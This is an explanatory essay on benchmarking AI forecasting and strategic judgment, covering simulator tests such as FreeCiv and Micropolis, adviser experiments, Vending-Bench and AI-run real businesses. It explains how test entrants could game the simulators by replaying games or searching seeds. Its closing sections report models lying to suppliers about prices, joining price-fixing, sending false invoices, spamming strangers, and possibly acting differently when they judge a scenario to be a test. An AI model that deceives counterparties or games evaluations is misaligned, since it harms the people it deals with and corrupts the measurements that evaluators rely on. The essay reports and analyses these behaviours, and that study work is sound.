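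Testers can look for such shortcuts before they publish a test, as Paleka and colleagues did with the weak classifier. It exposed clues in questions generated from news articles, but on yes/no questions from Metaculus it was right only 55% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The same check would work for a synthetic test. If a simple program can predict the answers without seeing the world report, a high score is weak evidence of reasoning about the world.

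Program errors can give an advantage too. Whenever a plane crashes in Micropolis, the game also announces a helicopter crash. Lee and colleagues noticed this and count only the plane crash. Otherwise, a developer who had read the code could have forecast helicopter crashes unusually well without understanding the city any better. In FreeCiv, the testing program observes each game through one civilization, and the researchers replaced one game because that civilization died out in 3.1% of the game's replays. Someone who knew which civilization the program used could assume that it would survive, though the advantage would be small.

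### Running the program during the test

The models in Lee and colleagues' study had only the report and no tools, so they couldn't run the simulator. An entrant in an open tournament who had the saved game could run 100 FreeCiv replays from it in about an hour on a cloud machine like the researchers'. The resulting estimates would have an average excess Brier score of at most 0.0025, about a fortieth of the best model's.

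The researchers propose giving models the full saved state and tools to search it. A model that also had a copy of FreeCiv could replay the game instead of reasoning about it, so the tester would have to keep the game off the model's machine and block its internet access.

In Micropolis, an entrant might not need the saved state. The built-in city, the starting seed and the number of turns determine everything that happens up to the snapshot, and the researchers used seed 42 for all 15 cities. An entrant could try seeds until the simulated history matched the one in the report, and would then have the complete city. Trying a million seeds up to year 20 would take about 61 hours on one core, or much less if the entrant stopped each run at the first mismatch. To prevent this, a tester would have to pick seeds at random from a range too large to search.

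A forecaster can run a simulation without gaming the test. An epidemiologist who simulates a real outbreak, for example, is doing the job well. When GPT-5.6 Sol wrote its own small simulator of FreeCiv in CivWorldBench, it had to work out which processes mattered and how they were connected. An entrant who runs the tester's own program skips that work, and can't do the same when forecasting a real war.

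The same distinction applies to training. A model trained on a million games of FreeCiv is better at forecasting FreeCiv. But if the improvement disappears in another simulator and on live questions, the higher score was misleading about the model's general forecasting ability, even if the developer didn't intend it to be.

### Private seeds, new simulators and hidden rules

Private seeds are the easiest defense, and they stop an entrant from looking up published answers, but they don't stop a developer from learning how games usually unfold. The comparison table that beat every model on FreeCiv's numerical questions was built entirely from other games, so changing the seed would not have made it useless.

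Switching to a new simulator would keep a developer from relying on stored results, since a table of FreeCiv results is no help in forecasting a fictional economy. Lee and colleagues have shown that their method works with three very different simulators, but they haven't shown that switching simulators removes the advantage of a developer who trained for the test. Each new simulator also needs its own questions, reports and repairs, and once the testers publish it, developers can train on it. The testers could keep it secret, but then outsiders couldn't check for errors like the helicopter crashes. As a compromise, they could keep a simulator private for one round of testing and release it afterwards.

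Testers could also keep the simulator and change its rules. Lee and colleagues propose varying the settings and withholding some of the rules, but they have not tested either idea, and they acknowledge that variation would not eliminate gaming. In CivWorldBench, different rules did not hurt GPT-5.6 Sol's forecasts, but Sol is a general-purpose model, so this result doesn't show how different rules would affect a model trained to excel at the standard game.

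Developers would probably respond by training models on thousands of games with randomly altered rules. A model trained this way could not rely on a fixed disaster rate or a memorized table of results. It would have to work out from each report how that world behaves, which is much closer to what the test is supposed to measure.

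## Strategic judgment: choosing well as well as predicting well

In a forecasting test, the model's answer does not affect the outcome, and the tester can score the answer once the outcome is known. A test of strategy must also give the model actions to choose from and a stated goal, because the plan that wins the most territory may not earn the most money. If the results depend on other people, the test needs opponents who respond to what the model does. The tester also needs a way to distinguish good decisions from lucky ones.

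### Separating a decision from its luck

Suppose a commander can reinforce a besieged town or hold the troops back. The town has a 70% chance of surviving with reinforcements and a 50% chance without them. If survival is the only goal, reinforcing is the better choice, but the town may still fall. Suppose a simulator then runs many pairs of continuations from the same saved game, one with each choice, using separate random numbers. On average, reinforcing will do better in only 35% of pairs, the two choices will give the same result in 50%, and reinforcing will look like a mistake in 15%.

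With about 90 replays of each choice, a tester has an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The tester can then estimate what decision theorists call regret:

regret = average result of the best available choice − average result of the choice made

Holding back has a regret of 20 percentage points, whether or not the town survives in any one replay. Regret is used to evaluate decisions in the same way that the excess score is used to evaluate forecasts.

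It is harder to measure, though, because the result depends on which choices the tester tries. Evacuating the town might have been better than either option tested. The result also depends on the opponents. If the enemy is a program that never attacks a reinforced town, reinforcing will look better than it would against a person who notices and attacks the next town instead.

### Live decisions and the option nobody took

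Real decisions are hard to judge because nobody sees what the rejected options would have led to. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents bargained over employees' belongings, and one agent with permission to spend up to $5 offered $3 for 19 ping-pong balls. The offer was good if the seller would have refused anything less, but poor if the seller would have taken $1. A forecast that the seller would accept $3 could be scored as soon as the seller replied, but judging the offer requires knowing how the seller would have replied to offers the agent never made.

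Trading is a partial exception, because market prices show what a different trade would have earned, as long as the trade is too small to move the market. But a backtest of a trading model can leak later knowledge, as any retrodiction can, and a short live contest depends mostly on luck. If returns are independent from day to day, a trader with a Sharpe ratio of 1 (an average annual return equal to its standard deviation, which is good for a fund) will still lose money in about 42% of two-week contests. It would take almost eight years of results to have an 80% chance of showing that the trader's average return is above zero.

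A contest in which models rank start-ups by how much money they will raise avoids leaks if it takes place before the fundraising ends, but it is still a forecasting test. An investor also has to decide what to pay, and can lose money on a successful company by paying too much.

Games about international crises offer many possible actions, but often no outcome counts as winning. A tester can compare a model's choices with those of experts, but this measures only agreement. Counting how often the model escalates doesn't show whether its behavior was wise. Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and betrayals, does have a winner, and Li and colleagues cite a program from Meta that reached human-level play in 2022. They also point out that a full-game score combines world knowledge, planning and execution, so a loss doesn't show which of these went wrong.

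### Reading other people's intentions

Forecasts about politics and business can test one part of strategic judgment, because they often depend on what a leader wants and will do. Liptay and colleagues asked expert human forecasters to look for strategic errors in 130 poor forecasts by an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6. About half were the agent's least accurate forecasts, and the rest were those that trailed FutureSearch's system by the most. That system was the stronger forecaster, with a Brier score of 0.119 against the agent's 0.130 on 1,367 past questions. The researchers ran the agent twice and kept only errors that it made both times.

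Even in this sample, the experts considered most forecasts high quality. They found significant strategic errors in 24 forecasts. Some were general forecasting mistakes, such as relying on a base rate after the process behind it had been disrupted, or showing that an extreme outcome was unlikely and then dismissing milder ones too. In others, the agent misjudged whether leaders would do what they said, or misunderstood what they wanted.

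One question was whether Nigeria's university lecturers would declare a strike of at least a week between mid-October and the end of 2025. Their union had just begun a two-week warning strike, and its president said there would be "no going back" in the next phase. The agent forecast 72% in one run and 75% in the other. But at the same press conference, the president had said the union would meet again before deciding on a longer strike. The agent noted this during its research but left it out of its final reasoning. FutureSearch's system forecast 30%, citing progress in the negotiations and the union's habit of giving the government a few weeks after a warning strike. The union suspended the warning strike in October and signed an agreement in December.

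In a second case, the agent gave a recycling and resource-use bill only a 30% to 35% chance of passing Brazil's lower house before the end of the year. The house had repeatedly scheduled votes on the bill in 2025 and never held them. FutureSearch's system gave it a 70% chance, and it passed. Liptay and colleagues say the agent failed to understand the politicians' incentives.

Comparing the agent with a stronger forecaster gives only part of the protection against hindsight that the researchers claim for it. They used the outcomes to find questions on which the agent had trailed the stronger system, so the stronger system was bound to look better on those questions. If the lecturers had gone on strike, the same two forecasts would have made the agent look like the better judge of union politics. The experts' reading of the press conference is better evidence of an error than the outcome is,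 because the agent had the relevant statement and ignored it. Since the researchers picked poor forecasts, 24 out of 130 is not an estimate of how often the agent makes such errors in general.

The study also tried to separate judging evidence from finding it. Four models forecast the same questions twice, first after doing their own research and then from summaries that the researchers supplied.

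| Model | Brier score with its own research | Brier score with supplied research |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.131 | 0.153 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.143 | 0.141 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.151 | 0.156 |
| Grok 4.20 Beta | 0.165 | 0.163 |

Opus led only when it could do its own research. Given the same evidence as the others, it came second to Gemini, so its lead seems to have come from finding better information rather than weighing it better.

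FutureSearch's system also devoted more of its written reasoning to how it might be wrong. This was among the three most prominent elements in 38% of its explanations, compared with 4% to 10% for the agents running on Opus, Gemini and GPT-5.4. The difference may reflect better judgment, or it may come from the structure FutureSearch designed for its system's explanations, since the other agents had none.

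### Advisers to a FreeCiv player

None of these forecasters had to act on a forecast. CivWorldBench's main tasks don't require it either, but Li and colleagues added two experiments in which a model plays one of the game's civilizations and other models advise it. The player was always Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, so differences in results should come from the advice and not from skill at commanding armies and cities.

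In the first experiment, the player controlled a civilization from turn 60 to turn 210 in 76 worlds, making a new plan at least every ten turns. In one condition it planned alone, and in the others it received forecasts and advice from Kimi K3 or from a second copy of its own model. The goal was the game's own civilization score. The player averaged 157.5 points without an adviser. Its average was 6.5 points higher with advice from the copy of its own model (95% interval −4.2 to 17.3) and 3.3 points higher with advice from Kimi K3 (−8.5 to 15.1). Both intervals include zero, and with results this variable, it would take about 410 worlds to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 6.5 points.

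The second experiment reduced the variation by focusing on single decisions. The researchers took 36 worlds and saved each at one moment, near turn 80, 120 or 170. The player wrote a plan for each world, then revised it once after reviewing it alone and once after advice from each of four models, making six plans including the original. The player carried out each plan four times for 20 turns, starting from the same saved game. The table compares the advised plans with the player's own revision. The middle columns show where each adviser scored between the floor and the ceiling on CivWorldBench's three groups of questions.

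| Adviser | Forecasts | Hidden traits and rules | Interventions | Gain in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 29.7% | 26.0% | 19.0% | +1.40 | −0.26 to 3.00 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33.5% | 19.7% | 37.7% | +1.28 | −0.47 to 3.11 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 24.1% | 12.3% | 19.7% | +0.19 | −1.38 to 1.69 |
| Kimi K3 | 36.6% | 2.8% | 26.7% | −0.66 | −2.70 to 1.33 |

The best forecaster of the four gave the least useful advice. General ability doesn't explain this, since Kimi scores 44 on the Artificial Analysis index and Sol scores 39. Li and colleagues conclude that tests should measure more than forecasting, including whether a model understands hidden facts and the effects of actions.

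However, the evidence that the advisers differ is weak. No adviser was significantly better than the player's own review. Opus beat Kimi by 1.94 points, with an interval from 0.55 to 3.54, but this is one of six comparisons between advisers, and the interval is not adjusted for multiple comparisons. Sol's lead over Kimi was slightly larger, but its interval included zero. The gap in forecasting skill between Kimi and Opus is also small.

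The explanation is even less certain. The advisers' gains follow the same order as their scores on hidden traits and rules, but with four models the two orders would match by luck one time in 24, and any of three groups of questions could have produced a match. The link with interventions is weaker. Sol predicted the direction of effects slightly better than Kimi, but it predicted their size much worse and scored lower on interventions overall.

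A further analysis gave clearer results. For each world, the researchers picked the plan that had scored best in two of its runs and checked its score in the other two. Choosing among all six plans was 2.36 points better than choosing between the original and the player's own revision (95% interval 0.80 to 4.19), so the advisers had added some useful plans. It is less clear whether this took insight, because four more attempts by the player might also have included a better plan, and the experiment did not test this.

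The advisers also forecast the results of all six plans without knowing who had written them. Choosing the plan with the best forecast did not clearly improve the results for any of the four advisers. The models could help produce a good plan, but they could not reliably identify it before someone tried it.

These results come from one player in one game, scored after 20 turns. A plan that invests in research may score poorly after 20 turns but well after 100. The four runs of each plan also differed mainly in the player's choices, because the researchers did not give the game a new random seed for each run.

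### Useful advice from a poor forecast

In one of the 36 worlds, the player's civilization had nine cities, 83 gold and an enemy fleet close by. Two of the cities had no defenders, and the player's plan treated their loss as certain. Opus noticed that the figure behind this, a probability of 1, was the chance of losing an undefended city if the enemy attacked it, and not the chance of an attack:

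chance of losing a city = chance of an attack × chance of losing the city if attacked

If the chance of an attack was 50%, for example, an undefended city had a 50% chance of falling. Opus also pointed to a third city, Capuan, where one more unit of musketeers would cut the chance that an attack succeeded from 81% to 3%. With the same chance of attack, the overall risk of losing it would fall from about 41% to 1.5%. The player bought the musketeers for 60 gold and moved another unit into one of the empty cities.

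After 20 turns, the revised plan averaged 3.75 surviving cities and 124 points, compared with 1.75 cities and 102 points for the original. Yet Opus had forecast the original plan's result badly. Its median forecast was 155 points, with only a 10% chance of less than 132, but the four runs ended between 83 and 111. Opus underestimated how badly the war would go but correctly saw where a defender would help most, which mattered more for the decision.

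In another world, a forecast that looks reasonable led to poor advice. Sol put the chance of losing any city in the next 20 turns at 7%, but still recommended raising taxes early and building more defenses. The player followed this advice and went further than Sol had suggested. No city fell under either plan, and the revised plan scored 171.5 points against 179.5 for the original. The revised plan also produced less research each turn. Because it changed both taxes and defenses, the result doesn't show how much either one mattered.

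Four runs without a lost city don't show that the precautions were a mistake. If Sol's 7% forecast was right, four such runs would occur about 75% of the time even without precautions. The forecast itself is a better argument against them, because at a 7% risk, precautions that lower the score by 8 points are worthwhile only if they prevent a loss of at least 114 points, well over half the civilization's score. One unusually good run of the original plan accounts for much of the 8-point gap. Without that run, the gap is about 3 points, and the precautions would still have to prevent a loss of about 45. Li and colleagues chose both cases after seeing the results, so the cases illustrate how good and bad advice can arise, but not how often.

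### A simulated year of vending machines

Businesses have a goal that is easy to state and measure. *Vending-Bench 2*, from Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that tests AI agents, gives a model $500 and a simulated vending machine to run for a year. The model is scored only on its final bank balance. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and restocks the machine. Demand varies with price, weather, season and day of the week. Some suppliers try to cheat, deliveries arrive late, and unhappy customers demand refunds.

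GPT-6 Astra leads the September leaderboard with an average of $15,515 over five runs. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 4.7 follow with averages of $11,182 and $10,937, but each has a margin of error of more than $1,000, so their order could easily change. Andon Labs has estimated that a good strategy would earn about $63,000 in a year, roughly four times Astra's result. The gap between a model's result and that estimate is a rough measure of regret, which most business tests lack.

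The balance measures reliability as well as strategy. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and a model that loses track of its stock or its notes will do badly however well it understands the market. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the benchmark as a test of reliability over long periods. Early models failed in this way. *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026) recounts that Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to contact the FBI after becoming convinced that someone had hacked its bank account.

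In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location and can email, trade with and undercut one another. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) compares the two formats:

| Model | Alone (six runs) | Against the other two (four games) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 |

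GPT-6 Sol led in both and won three of the four games. The other two models swapped ranks, but they were less than $200 apart in the Arena. Three models from an earlier Arena round are also advisers in CivWorldBench. In that round, played in July, GPT-5.6 Sol finished with about $7,400, Claude Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200, according to TechFeed. Opus 5 had earned more than GPT-5.6 Sol when each ran a business alone. Kimi K3's distant third place is consistent with its weak results as an adviser, but a single Arena round is little evidence.

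*AutoVend* (2026) lists similar tests by other researchers, set in simulated online stores, a cross-border shop and a supermarket. Most of them also score a model by the money it makes.

### The same business in a real office

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs put a version of Claude in charge of a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop lost money at first, partly because employees talked Claude into selling tungsten cubes well below cost. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the shop rarely had a losing week in the second phase, when newer models ran it and it had expanded to New York and London.

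That improvement can't be credited to the models alone. Anthropic also added tools that showed what each item had cost, required the shopkeeper to check prices and delivery times before answering a customer, and introduced a second AI agent as its manager. The manager cut discounts by about 80% but tripled refunds, and Anthropic suspects the shop may have made money despite the manager. The customers had also changed, because employees had begun to lose interest after months of pressing the shopkeeper for bargains. In a simulation, a tester could give the old and new models the same customers.

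An AI-run kiosk still showed weaknesses when it faced new opponents at the Wall Street Journal's offices. According to Futurism, the kiosk, which had $1,000, ordered a PlayStation 5, bottles of wine and a live fish, and went broke. Andon Labs drew on its experience with real machines to make the Vending-Bench 2 simulation harder, adding dishonest suppliers and demands for refunds.

According to technews, the best models could run a real vending machine at a profit by the end of 2025. This broadly agrees with the simulation, but Project Vend used one model at a time, so it gives no ranking to compare with the leaderboard.

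AI agents have done worse with larger businesses. In April 2026 Andon Labs gave agents a store in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm. Both had to pay rent and human staff, and both were still losing money in September. In *When an AI Agent Opens a New Store*, one of the company's founders says the store's agent can buy stock, set prices and find staff, but may lack "a strategic element" needed to make a profit.

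### Starting a company with real money

In Vending-Bench, someone has already decided what the business is and where its customers are. Andon Labs' newest test leaves those decisions to the model. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, describes the rules. Three models each started five real companies, with $1,000, a bank account and a web browser for each. They could advertise but not send unsolicited messages, and had to deliver every product within 24 hours. The companies opened on November 30, 2026, and ran for 77 hours. All 15 lost money, as the figures in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* show:

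| Model | Sales | Average loss per company | Range of losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 | $18 to $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 | $95 to $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 | $130 to $311 |

Astra came first without selling anything. It spent only about $65 per company on advertising. According to 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), it had calculated that doing nothing would be most profitable. Andon Labs attributes this conclusion more to pessimism than to data.

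Astra may have been right to be cautious about advertising in a contest that lasted 77 hours and counted only profit, since a company that spent nothing would have beaten all 15 companies. But nobody knows what Astra's companies would have earned with more advertising, so its caution could have been good judgment or a missed opportunity. Fable found paying customers, which would matter more in a contest that lasted a year.

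Five companies per model are also too few for a firm ranking. One of Fable's companies, which sold funeral programs, lost $503, and without it Fable's average loss would have been about $128. The differences between Astra and Fable and between Fable and Gemini could easily be due to luck. Only the gap between Astra and Gemini is large compared with the variation among their companies.

The order partly matches the simulation, where slightly older versions of the models competed and GPT-6 Astra earned $15,515 to Claude Fable 5.1's $5,422. The agreement means little, because Astra won the simulated contest by making the most money but won the real one by spending the least.

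Two other experiments with real money ended without new revenue. Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* gave Sol $350, a working iPhone app with 61 users, and the instruction to grow the business. Sol improved the app's code but spent most of the day looking for a way to reach customers, and after 24 hours the app had 66 users and no new revenue. Sol averages $9,619 on Vending-Bench 2. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven models each had $300 and 72 hours. They earned nothing, and most of them chose to stay idle for more than half the time. Bottleneck Labs paid about $2,800 for the models' computing, nearly eight times what the models spent on business.

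One or three days is very little time to build a business, and many human founders would also have sold nothing, though the experiments had no human comparison. The experiments do show that success at running a simulated machine with a steady flow of customers is poor evidence that a model can find its own customers.

### Profit from lying

A model can also raise its balance by lying. In Vending-Bench 2, Claude Opus 5.5 paid one supplier $1.35 per soda, then told another it was paying $1.00. The second supplier matched the invented price. Claude also once multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as an old supplier's rates. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model could see the true figure or its reasoning shows it made the number up. By this standard, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 also lied to suppliers.

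A high bank balance can come from good negotiation or from successful lying. A real supplier might check a false story, refuse further business or sue, and a simulation that leaves out these consequences rewards plans that would fail in the real world. Lying was not necessary for a high score, since GPT-6 Astra never lied and earned the most. Refusing to collude may have reduced Opus 5.5's earnings, though. Opus 5 proposed or joined a price-fixing scheme in all six of its Arena games, while Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and always rejected it. But Opus 5.5 also earned less than Opus 5 when running a business alone, with no rivals to collude with, so its refusal can't fully explain its weaker results.

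Models might also treat a simulated supplier differently from a real one. Vending-Bench's instructions say that the model will be judged solely on its bank balance, and a model that treats the scenario as a test may regard lying as harmless. Experiments with real money suggest that misconduct has other causes too. In Bottleneck Labs' trial, Qwen 3.8 sent strangers invoices for more than $12,000 of work it had not done, and Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses and sent them spam. The organizers cancelled the invoices immediately.

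But these were different models with different tasks, and the real experiments may also have looked like tests to the models. A better comparison would give one model the same negotiation many times, with signs of a simulation in only half the runs, and count the lies in each half. Testers would also have to check which runs the model treated as real, because it may miss signs that are obvious to them.
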